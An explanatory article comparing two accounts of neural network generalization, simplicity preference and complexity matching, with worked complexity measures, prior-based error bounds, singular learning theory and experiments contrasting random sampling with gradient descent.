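# Complexity matching and simplicity preference as explanations of neural network generalization

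## What do the two accounts claim?

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes the weights until the outputs agree with a set of examples. In practice, the important measure is generalization, or how well the trained network predicts on data outside its training set. Networks often generalize well, and researchers still disagree about why.

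According to the simplicity preference explanation, networks favour the simplest function that fits their data. According to complexity matching, each network design favours functions of a certain complexity, and a network generalizes when that complexity is close to the complexity of the rule behind the data. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the rule is complicated.

### Why fitting the data is not enough

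Isola's MIT lecture *NN Generalization* (2024) presents the puzzle with results from Zhang and colleagues (2017). They trained Inception, an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Without the usual methods for reducing overfitting, the network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of new ones correctly. When they trained it again with random labels on the training images, it still matched 100% of those labels, but it classified only 9.78% of new images correctly, about the 10% expected from guessing.

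The network can fit pure noise, so it can also fit the real data in ways that generalize badly. For example, training it on a mixture of correctly labelled images and other images with random labels can produce weights that classify the first group perfectly but give the second group their random labels. Ordinary training could also end at such weights, but it usually doesn't.

Training examples alone give a learner no reason to prefer one output over another on inputs it has not seen. A function of three yes/no variables has eight possible inputs and gives 0 or 1 for each, so there are $2^8 = 256$ such functions. If a learner sees the correct output for five of the eight inputs, $2^3 = 8$ functions still fit. For any unseen input, four of those functions give 0 and four give 1. With seven variables there are $2^{128}$ functions, and after 64 examples $2^{64}$ of them still fit, about 18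 billion billion. According to a commentary from the University of Oxford, the overwhelming majority of the functions available to a network are complex and generalize poorly, so a network that generalizes must have a strong bias against them.

### Target, bias and prior

The target function, written $F$, is the true rule from inputs to outputs. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over others that fit the training data equally well. Isola gives the example of a filing cabinet as a learner without a useful inductive bias. It stores every training pair and has no output for any other input.

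An architecture is the fixed design of a network: the number of layers, their widths, their connections and the operations they apply. In the simplest design, each layer computes $\phi(Wx + b)$. It multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W$, adds further weights $b$ (called biases, which are unrelated to inductive bias), and applies an activation function $\phi$ to each number in the result. The activation function has to be non-linear, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The popular ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GELU is a similar but smooth function, tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and some special-purpose networks use a sine wave.

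A network with all its weights drawn at random and no training still computes some function. The probability that it computes a given function $f$ is $P(f)$, and these probabilities together make up the prior over functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes inductive bias as such a prior, which favours some functions among the many that fit the data.

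The prior is very uneven across functions, even when the weights are spread evenly. *Deep lifts* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, cites evidence that this unevenness captures a significant part of the bias found after training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. The two accounts share this premise but differ on what the prior must favour for the network to generalize.

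### Measuring complexity by hand

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute it in general, so researchers use stand-ins. Three of these are easy to work out on paper. Take a function with eight possible inputs in a row, and these outputs:

0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1

Total variation is the sum of the steps between neighbouring outputs, counting each step as positive. The list has seven steps of size 1, so its total variation is 7, the maximum for eight zeros and ones. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measure a real network's total variation by drawing straight lines between pairs of training inputs, adding up the steps in the output along each line, and averaging the sums.

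Fourier complexity treats the list as a sum of waves and takes their average frequency, giving strong waves more weight:

$$C_{\text{Fourier}}(f) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\tilde f(k)|\, k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\tilde f(k)|}$$

Here $k$ is the number of cycles a wave completes over the list, $|\tilde f(k)|$ is the strength of that wave, and $K$ is the highest possible frequency, which is 4 for a list of eight outputs. Apart from a constant, the alternating list is a single wave of four cycles, so its Fourier complexity is 4, again the maximum.

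Lempel-Ziv complexity comes from a compression algorithm. One version reads the list from left to right and cuts it into pieces, ending a piece at the first symbol that breaks a copy of something earlier. The alternating list falls into three pieces, 0, 1 and 010101, since everything after the second output is a copy. Two other lists help for comparison:

| Outputs | Total variation | Fourier complexity | Lempel-Ziv pieces |
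|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 1.59 | 3 |
| 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 7 | 4.00 | 3 |
| 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 4 | 2.37 | 5 |

The alternating list is as complex as possible by the first two measures but simple by Lempel-Ziv. A short program can also produce it by printing "01" four times. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Redshift* that frequency and compressibility are closely correlated among the functions of untrained networks, so such disagreements between measures may be rare there. But many targets that people care about resemble the alternating list, such as whether a whole number is odd or even.

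Program length depends on the programming language. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues more generally that any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some kind of simplicity preference. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore has almost no content without a specified measure of simplicity.

### Simplicity preference as a ladder

The clearest statement of simplicity preference is an informal reply by Lucius Bushnaq on the forum LessWrong, in *All of lukemarks's Comments + Replies*. The user lukemarks had summarized *Neural Redshift* and asked whether it made learned internal optimizers more or less likely. Bushnaq answered from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. Bushnaq wrote that, in a good architecture, simple solutions take up exponentially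 more of the space of possible weights than complex ones. On this account, the network ends up with a function of complexity 1 if one fits the training data, otherwise with one of complexity 2 if one fits, and so on.

In symbols, let $V$ be the set of all functions that fit the training data, $C(f)$ the complexity of a function, and $f^*$ the function that the trained network computes. Then

$$C(f^*) = \min_{f \in V} C(f)$$

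Only the data can move the network to a more complex function. Each new example may rule out some functions but can never bring one back, so the complexity of the simplest function that still fits either stays the same or rises. The target's complexity does not appear in the formula. Bushnaq wrote that the architecture needs no bias toward the complexity of the target and "just needs to always prefer simpler fits to more complex ones."

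The formula is a little stricter than what Bushnaq wrote. "Exponentially more space" makes the lower rung overwhelmingly likely, but not certain. The rungs also aren't exactly levels of Kolmogorov complexity, since Bushnaq says the theory favours some mixture of short programs and fast ones.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes a similar but more ambitious claim. Mathematicians proved long ago that networks can approximate practically any function, but that ability does not explain generalization. The paper argues that to generalize, a network needs a universal inductive bias, an ideal it can approach as models and computing power grow.

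### Complexity matching in three propositions

*Neural Redshift* is the source of the rival account. The name is an analogy with the physical effects that shift a signal toward low frequencies. Teney and colleagues put forward three propositions:

1. Each architecture has a bias toward functions of a particular level of complexity, and that level need not be low.
2. The level is already visible in networks with random weights.
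3. A network generalizes when the level its architecture prefers matches the complexity of the target function.

They also give a formal version. Pick an architecture $f$ and a way of drawing its weights at random, $p_{\text{prior}}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Write $\bar f$ for the network with random weights and $f^*$ for the same architecture after training. $C$ is a complexity measure that returns a single number. Then there is a number $c$, the preferred complexity of the architecture, such that

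$$C(\bar f) = c \ \text{ with very high probability, and } \ C(f^*) = g(c)$$

The function $g$ describes how training changes complexity. It is monotonic and meant to be increasing, so an architecture whose random networks are more complex also ends training with a more complex function. Nobody knows the exact shape of $g$, so the complexity after training usually can't be predicted from $c$.

For the proposition about matching, take two architectures $f_1$ and $f_2$ with preferred complexities $c_1$ and $c_2$, and let $\text{perf}$ be a score on held-out data, such as test accuracy. Then

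$$|C(F) - g(c_1)| < |C(F) - g(c_2)| \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{perf}(f_1^*) > \text{perf}(f_2^*)$$

Under complexity matching, the better of two architectures at generalizing is the one whose complexity after training is closer to the target's. Suppose the target has complexity 8 on some scale, and two architectures end training at 3 and 7. Their distances from the target are 5 and 1, so the second should generalize better. An architecture that ends at 15 would do worse than either, because overshooting hurts generalization as much as falling short by the same amount. If the target had complexity 3 instead, the first architecture would do best. On this view, ReLU is popular because many targets people care about happen to be simple.

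Taken literally, the implication is very strong, since a single pair of architectures that violates it would refute it. One complexity value cannot support such a strong claim because many different functions share the same value. Of the 256 possible lists of eight zeros and ones, 70 have a total variation of exactly 4, so a network can match the target's level exactly and still compute the wrong function. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this in their main text, calling matching beneficial but not sufficient. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) similarly criticizes the measures, most of which are too coarse to tell architectures apart. The implication is defensible as a tendency for closer matches to generalize better, other things being equal.

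The formula also doesn't include the training data, although the data affect what a network learns. Elsewhere in the paper, Teney and colleagues write that the learned function can depart from the preferred level of complexity just enough to fit the training points, and that this preferred level strongly influences the function's shape between those points.

### Where the predictions part

On both accounts, an architecture that prefers low complexity should do well on a simple target, so success there is consistent with either one. Complexity matching also allows simplicity as a sensible default. Teney and colleagues (2025) accept that simplicity is a good bet on average, but deny that it is the best choice for every task.

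The two accounts make different predictions when the target function is complex. Suppose two architectures both fit the training data perfectly, but one has a low preferred complexity and the other a high one. If complexity matching is right, the second should predict better on new data because its trained complexity is closer to the target's, provided it doesn't overshoot. If the ladder account is right, the first can also learn the target, given enough data. It will learn more complex functions as examples rule out the simpler ones, and it will reach the target once nothing simpler fits. So when a simplicity-preferring network fails on a complex task, the remedy is more data under the ladder account and a different architecture under complexity matching.

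How well a simplicity preference generalizes depends on how it measures simplicity. Suppose a learner sees the first four outputs of the alternating list 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1. If simplicity means low total variation, the simplest fit repeats the last value, giving 0 1 0 1 1 1 1 1, and gets the fifth output wrong. Adding the correct fifth output to the data changes the simplest fit to 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0, which gets the sixth wrong, and the same happens for each remaining output. If simplicity means short program length, "repeat 01" is already among the simplest fits after four outputs, and it predicts the rest of the list correctly. Preferences for smooth functions and for short programs are both simplicity preferences, but only the second generalizes on this target.

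The ladder account can also be defended against apparent counterexamples. Bushnaq granted that it is easy to make up architectures with bad inductive biases, and that singular learning theory does not predict that ReLU will do better than tanh. The account is therefore a claim about good architectures, and a defender can always say that a failed network did not have one. The hardest case to explain away would be an architecture with a proven preference for simple functions that, despite ample data, generalizes worse on a complex target than an architecture that prefers complex functions.

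## Why would a network settle on the simplest function that fits?

The ladder account depends on Bushnaq's claim that simple functions take up far more of the space of weights than complex ones. If so, a learner that picked at random among the weight settings that fit its data would usually get a simple function, even without an explicit preference for simplicity.

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the rule that matches each weight setting to the function the network computes the parameter-function map. Many settings produce the same function because parts of a network can be idle. Each neuron computes one number and passes it on. If all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any values without changing the network's output. A function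 that needs only a few neurons therefore leaves most of the other weights free to vary.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with programs instead of networks. Suppose every program is a string of 20 bits, and the computer ignores everything after the first END marker. A function with a 5-bit description, marker included, leaves 15 bits free, so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ of the roughly one million strings compute it, or 1 in 32. A function with a 15-bit description leaves 5 bits free, so 1 string in 32,768 computes it. If all strings are equally likely, the first function is 1,024 times as likely as the second. Without the padding, each valid description would count once, and the two functions would be equally likely.

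Training data rule out functions but don't change the odds among those that remain. Let $P(S)$ be the total prior probability of all functions that fit a training set $S$. A random draw from the fitting weights then gives a function $f$ with probability

$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)} \ \text{ if } f \text{ fits } S, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

If both functions in the example fit the data, the shorter one is still 1,024 times as likely. So for random draws, the ladder follows from the prior alone, provided a real network's prior has this shape.

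### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that it does, using this bound:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable approximation of the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on $f$. Ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of 1,024 when $a = 1$, but by a factor of only 32 when $a = 0.5$.

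The bound is a weaker form of an older theorem about random programs. If a universal computer runs a randomly chosen program, the probability $P_U(x)$ that it outputs $x$ satisfies $K(x) = -\log_2 P_U(x)$ up to a constant, as *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) explains in its background section. A network is not a universal computer, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a version for simpler maps that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018.

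Complex outputs must be improbable because a probable output always has a short description. Given a description of the map, a program can work out the probability of every output and assign short codes to the likely ones. An output with probability 1/1,024 gets a code of about ten bits. The map's description and this code together form a program for the output, so the output's complexity can't be much above ten bits plus the length of the map's description.

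The argument has five conditions:

1. The map must be simple compared with its typical outputs. For a network, the map consists of filling a fixed architecture with weights and evaluating it on every input, which takes a short program.
2. There must be many more weight settings than functions.
3. The number of functions must be large.
4. The map must be non-linear.
5. The map must not mainly produce outputs that look random but have short programs, like the digits of π. A compression algorithm would wrongly rate these as complex.

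Valle Pérez and colleagues judged that networks clearly meet the first four conditions. They called the fifth the least understood, and their empirical support for it was that they saw no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity.

The theorem only sets an upper limit on each function's probability, so it doesn't establish that a network has any bias. A network that gave all $2^{128}$ functions of seven yes/no inputs the same probability would also satisfy the limit, and a particular simple function's probability may be far below it. The evidence that real networks are biased comes from sampling them.

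Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one output. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. When the functions were ranked by frequency, the $r$-th had a probability close to $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$. By this formula the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, whereas a uniform distribution would give it about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the choice of distribution for the random weights made little difference. They estimated that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. This estimate is extrapolated from the formula, since only about ten orders of magnitude could be measured directly with ten billion draws.

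For a larger network, they had to estimate probabilities indirectly. They used a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and recorded the labels that 250 random versions of it gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more probable labellings were again simpler, this time with complexity measured by how easily small changes to an image change its label.

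A prior of this kind also gives a guarantee about error. Suppose a learner draws at random from the functions that fit $m$ training examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of examples, its expected error $\epsilon$ on new data satisfies

$$-\ln(1 - \epsilon) \le \frac{\ln \frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln \frac{2m}{\delta}}{m - 1}$$

The guarantee is strong when the prior gives a good deal of probability to the functions that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(S)$ for 10,000 training images, with the ten classes merged into two so that guessing gives 50% error. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the convolutional network's actual error was 2.3% and the guaranteed limit was 13.4%. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 32.0% and 48.5%. For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 the limit was 51.8%, so it guaranteed nothing better than guessing. The limits were loose,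 but they ranked the datasets correctly and rose with the actual error as the researchers replaced more labels with random ones.

### Hiding a small network inside a large one

The upper bound limits how probable complex functions can be, but a proof of generalization also needs a lower bound on the probability of the right function. Buzaglo and colleagues derived one by direct counting.

They analysed a procedure called guess and check: draw all the weights at random, test the network on the training set, and repeat until a network gets every example right. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a single draw computes exactly the target function. Since the target fits every example, the procedure needs on average at most $1/\tilde p$ draws. In effect it chooses from a list of about $1/\tilde p$ functions. A function with error of at least $\varepsilon$ passes a test of $N$ independent examples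 with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. When $N$ is large enough, probably no bad function on the list passes. The exact condition for an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$ is

$$N > \frac{-\ln \tilde p + 3 \ln (2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

To find a lower limit for $\tilde p$, suppose that a small network, the "teacher", computes the target. Each weight can take one of $Q$ values, including zero, as in a computer with limited precision. In the simplest case both networks have $d_0$ inputs and one hidden layer, with $d_1^*$ neurons in the teacher and $d_1$ in the large network. The large network computes the target if $d_1^*$ of its neurons copy the teacher's and all its other neurons have outgoing weights of zero. This fixes $d_0 d_1^*$ incoming weights and $d_1$ outgoing ones. All the remaining weights are free,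 so

$$\tilde p \ge Q^{-(d_0 d_1^* + d_1)}$$

Suppose a teacher with 3 hidden neurons and a large network with 100 both take 10 inputs, and each weight has 16 possible values. The large network has 1,100 weights, but copying the teacher into it fixes only $30 + 100 = 130$ of them. For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives a requirement of about 3,700 examples. A classical calculation that counts every possible setting of the 1,100 weights gives about 30,500.

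If the large network has 200 hidden neurons instead of 100, the number of examples required rises from about 3,700 to about 6,500. The proof therefore explains why extra neurons do little harm, but not the common finding that larger networks generalize better.

Nobody knows how small a teacher can be for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated what their bound would need to account for the performance of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would need a teacher that makes no errors, with a twentieth of ResNet50's width and about 159,000 weights. They had no way to check whether such a network exists.

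The counting breaks down when weights are continuous, because the probability of drawing any exact value is then zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang solve this problem by letting the copied weights vary within narrow intervals. They start from a small ReLU network, the "witness", of width $w$ and depth $d$, which computes the target to within half of a chosen tolerance. They then embed it in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$ by reserving $w$ neurons in each layer for the copy:

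- The weights that connect copied neurons to each other must stay close to the witness's values.
- The weights from copied neurons to surplus neurons must be small, and the bias of each surplus neuron must be strongly negative, so that the ReLU always outputs zero.
- The weights leading out of surplus neurons can take any value, because they only ever multiply zero.

Each of the $W$ neurons in a layer has $w$ incoming weights from copied neurons, so the construction restricts roughly $wW$ weights per layer and $wWD$ across all $D$ layers. With $w = 10$ and $W = 1{,}000$, that is about 1% of all the weights. If each restricted weight can vary over a fraction $1/q$ of its full range, the embedded copies fill at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of the space of weights.

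Settings that generalize badly have to fit the training data by luck. A setting whose error rate on new data is $t$ or more fits $n$ examples with probability at most $e^{-tn}$, so on average these lucky settings fill at most that fraction of the space. The good copies outweigh them once $tn$ is greater than $wWD \log q$. The depth of the witness enters through $q$. A small change in a weight can grow by a constant factor at every layer of the witness, so the intervals have to shrink exponentially with $d$, and $\log q$ grows in proportion to $d$. The error of a random fitting network is therefore at most of order

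$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

apart from logarithms and a factor for the numbers of inputs and outputs. "Error" here is the probability that a prediction on a new input misses the target by more than the tolerance.

Suppose the witness has width 10 and depth 3, and the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10. Then $wdWD$ is 300,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, three million examples bring the error down to 10%, although the large network has about nine million weights. If the smallest network for the target were as large as the whole architecture, $wdWD$ would become $W^2D^2$, or 100 million, and reaching 10% error would take a billion examples.

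The learner doesn't need to know $w$ or $d$. The theorem holds for every witness that fits inside the architecture, so the smallest one gives the strongest guarantee. The same large network and learning method therefore get a better guarantee on targets with smaller witnesses. This is close to the ladder, with the size of the smallest ReLU network as the measure of complexity. A short program doesn't improve the guarantee for a function that has no small ReLU network.

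Madhow and Wang also extended the result to data with wrong labels. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels are wrong and the network must fit them all, the guaranteed error stops falling at around $W\epsilon$. For a network of width $W = 1{,}000$, the guarantee is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong, and real datasets often contain more errors than that.

### Singular learning theory's trade-off

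Guess and check discards every network that doesn't fit the data and treats the rest as equal. A Bayesian learner instead keeps all weight settings and gives each a probability, which rises with its prior probability and with how well it predicts the data. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how much of the total probability each region of weights receives as the amount of data grows.

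The amount is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is called the free energy of the region. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, give Watanabe's formula for a whole model. Without its smaller terms, and applied to one region, it is

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region, and the logarithm is natural. The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as fitting the data requires more precision.

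In episode 31 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained $\lambda$ by counting squares. If the loss near its minimum looks like a sum of ten squares, one for each of ten weights, then $\lambda$ is $10/2 = 5$. If it is a sum of only eight squares, two weights can change without affecting the loss, and $\lambda$ is 4. The logarithm comes from the volume of weights that fit $n$ examples nearly as well as the best ones, meaning those with an excess loss of at most about $1/n$. Where the loss is a sum of $k$ squares, these weights form a ball of radius $1/\sqrt n$ in $k$ dimensions. Its volume shrinks like $n^{-k/2}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\frac{k}{2}\log n$.

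The solution with the lowest loss may not have the lowest $\lambda$. Suppose a complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower per example than a simple solution's, but its $\lambda$ is 10 higher. Its advantage in the formula is $0.01n$ and its disadvantage is $10 \ln n$. The two are equal at about 9,100 examples.

| Examples | Advantage of lower loss | Disadvantage of higher λ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
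| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | simple, by 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 91.0 | simple, by about 3 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | complex, by about 2,700 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 99.0 | complex, by 7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

The learner switches almost completely from one solution to the other within a narrow range of dataset sizes. If two solutions fit equally well, the loss terms cancel and the odds in favour of the simpler one are $n$ to the power of the difference in $\lambda$. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 1, the odds are 10,000 to 1.

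The formula differs slightly from Bushnaq's ladder, in which the network moves to a higher level of complexity only when no function at the current level fits the data. Under the formula, a simple solution can be favored despite a worse fit when data are scarce. As data become plentiful, a more complex solution can replace it even if the data don't clearly rule out the simple one.

The formula differs from practice in two ways. First, it applies when $n$ is very large. *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform* describes networks with many neurons for which the leading term of the free energy is instead an integral over the distribution of neurons. In an idealized setting, this holds until the number of examples becomes exponential in the number of neurons, which no dataset would reach for a wide network. Second, the formula describes a Bayesian learner that sees more and more data, whereas training in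 practice adjusts one set of weights over time. Murfet told AXRP that applying the prediction to training is not rigorous. Murfet's group did find distinct stages in the training of language models with about three million weights, as the analogy suggests, but Murfet considered it unclear whether such stages matter in very large models.

### Low λ is not the same as a short program

The learning coefficient depends on how an architecture represents a function. Let $g$ be a long table of arbitrary numbers, and consider a learner with a single weight $\theta$ that computes

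$$f(x) = (1 - \theta^3)\, g(x)$$

At $\theta = 0$ the model reproduces the table, and at $\theta = 1$ it always outputs zero. If the table is the target, the squared error near $\theta = 0$ is proportional to $\theta^6$. The tolerated range of $\theta$ then shrinks like $n^{-1/6}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/6. If zero is the target, the error near $\theta = 1$ is proportional to $(\theta - 1)^2$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. By this measure the arbitrary table is simpler than the constant zero, although the table's shortest program may be millions of times longer.

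Joar Skalse made a related objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, using the example of a learner that has 15 weights and computes polynomials of degree four. It has more weights than it needs and meets the theory's assumptions, but Skalse argued that it would not generalize well. If so, a theorem that covers both this learner and neural networks can't be the whole reason networks generalize. A defender can answer that Kolmogorov complexity also depends on an arbitrary choice, the programming language, but changing the language alters program lengths by at most a fixed amount. Changing the architecture can reverse an ordering by $\lambda$, and more data only strengthens the effect of that reversal.

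Troiani and Murfet showed where the two measures meet. They considered the Solomonoff distribution $M$, which gives a string of data a high probability if many short programs produce it. For any Bayesian model that a computer can run and that meets Watanabe's conditions, they proved

$$-\log M(\text{data}) \le nL + \lambda \log n + \text{smaller terms}$$

The left side of the inequality is essentially the length of the best code for the data. The smaller terms include a constant that covers the description of the model. In the table example, this constant would have to cover the whole table, which is why its $\lambda$ can be so low. A low $\lambda$ therefore implies a short code for the data only if the architecture is easy to describe and the loss is low. The inequality works in only one direction, so data with a short program may still have a high $\lambda$, or no good fit at all, in a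 given architecture.

In 2025, in *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq derived a link that doesn't depend on very large datasets. Consider a Bayesian learner whose prior is uniform over a bounded region of weights, and pick any weight setting $w^*$ in it. Over $n$ examples, the learner's total expected error, in bits, is at most

$$(\text{total error of } w^*) + n\varepsilon + \log_2 \frac{V}{V_\varepsilon}$$

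where $V$ is the volume of the whole region and $V_\varepsilon$ is the volume of the settings that match the predictions of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ on every possible input. The last term is the number of bits needed to locate the function among the weights. It plays the same role as program length in the corresponding bound for a learner that searches over programs. The bound also holds when new data come from a different source than the training data, for which the standard theory gives no guarantee. The price is that $V_\varepsilon$ counts only settings that agree on all inputs, and not merely on average over typical ones.

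It is an open question whether this number of bits is close to the length of a program. Bushnaq conjectured that a learner based on programs does nearly as well as one based on a network, with a penalty equal to the length of the network's description. That is plausible because a program can simulate a network. If the rungs in the ladder account were program lengths, the account would need the reverse conjecture, that a network does nearly as well as a search over programs. Bushnaq thought this was probably false in general, because some architectures can't simulate a computer. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can do so when they write out intermediate steps. But Bushnaq had not proved the reverse conjecture even for transformers, because it was hard to stop unused weights from interfering with the simulated program.

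### Is gradient descent needed?

The arguments so far apply to learners that sample weights or average over them. Gradient descent instead follows a path from one random setting of the weights, so it could favour certain solutions for reasons unrelated to how much of weight space they fill.

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared training with random sampling directly on their small Boolean network. They trained it many times on 118 of the 128 possible inputs and recorded how often it learned each function. The frequencies were close to their estimates for random sampling, with some scatter. The test was narrow, because with ten inputs left over only 1,024 functions can fit any one training set. Plain stochastic gradient descent also failed to fit the data, so they used two variants of it. On the image tasks, they found a sign that training and random sampling differ, since the weights of trained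 networks varied much less than their calculations assumed. When they used the measured values instead, the maximum error they could guarantee rose above 50%. They suggested that gradient descent may have a stronger bias toward good solutions than random sampling.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes how two later groups reached opposite conclusions using guess and check. In 2022, Chiang and colleagues reported that randomly sampled networks generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalize well fill much more space than those that generalize poorly. In 2024, Peleg and Hein found that random sampling did worse than stochastic gradient descent. They attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialized their networks and normalized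 the loss. In Peleg and Hein's tests, extra width helped gradient descent but not random sampling.

Both groups had to use tiny datasets because almost no random network fits a large training set, which makes guess and check impractical. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples with two classes. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a method from physics to study much larger training sets, and found that typical networks that fit the data often matched or beat those trained with well-tuned gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement, so they studied sizes in between.

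Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1. The base model had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper model had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many hidden neurons. They trained each model on 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Both datasets have ten classes, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

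They estimated how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, rather than drawing settings at random until one happened to fit. Their algorithm moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is and tends to reject moves toward combinations it has found to be common, so it reaches rare ones, including those where the network fits every training image. When the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, its estimates are close to the true proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

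The table gives their test accuracies in percent. The first number in each cell is for the most common kind of network that fits the training data, which random sampling would almost always find. The second is for gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and the third is for stochastic gradient descent, which uses small batches.

| Dataset and model | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
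|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
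| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient descent on the whole training set beat random sampling by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images, and by 5 to 14 points with 600. Pakman and colleagues concluded that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. If so, Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues come from opposite ends of this range of data sizes.

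The numbers support this only in part. Most of the narrowing happened between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, stochastic gradient descent's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. Gaps in percentage points also tend to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy. From 30 to 600 images, the ratio of random sampling's errors to gradient descent's rose for all three models on MNIST and fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. For the base model on MNIST, it rose from 1.7 to 2.2. These are also small networks with two-valued weights, so the results may not carry over to ordinary ones.

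Still, the experiment shows that much of the ability to generalize doesn't need gradient descent. A typical network that fit 600 training examples, chosen without regard to quality, classified 66% to 77% of new images correctly. Gradient descent improved on this by a useful amount. A theory of the prior can therefore explain much of the generalization in these networks, but not all of it.

Gradient descent can fail to find a simple function even when the prior favours it. In a comment on *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Kaarel raised the example of a rule that depends on whether an odd number of inputs in some hidden subset are 1. The rule is short, and basic linear algebra recovers the subset from examples, yet networks struggle to learn it. A small ReLU network can compute the rule, so the embedding proofs cover it, and a random fitting network would generalize given enough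 data. The difficulty must therefore lie in the search, since small steps reveal almost nothing about which inputs belong to the subset. Bushnaq replied that the failure of local search on some problems doesn't refute the broader comparison between training and a search over programs. The failure does limit the ladder account, because a network can reach the lowest rung that fits only if training can find it.

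### Spectral bias is about the order of learning

Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn the slowly varying parts of a target before the rapidly varying ones. Pakman and colleagues cite Arpit and colleagues, who found in 2017 that networks tend to learn simple or low-frequency patterns before they memorize noise. Since frequency is also a measure of a function's complexity, spectral bias is easy to confuse with a prior that favours simple functions.

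If a target rises steadily from left to right with a small, fast ripple on top, a network with spectral bias will have learned the slope but not the ripple halfway through training. When it finally fits the training data exactly, it reproduces both at every training point. Spectral bias describes the order in which a network learns the parts of a function, whereas the prior concerns how much of the space of weights each possible final function fills. Guess and check keeps or discards each network whole, without training it, so spectral bias can't explain why randomly sampled networks generalize. Learning the slope first also doesn't show that more weight settings produce functions without the ripple.

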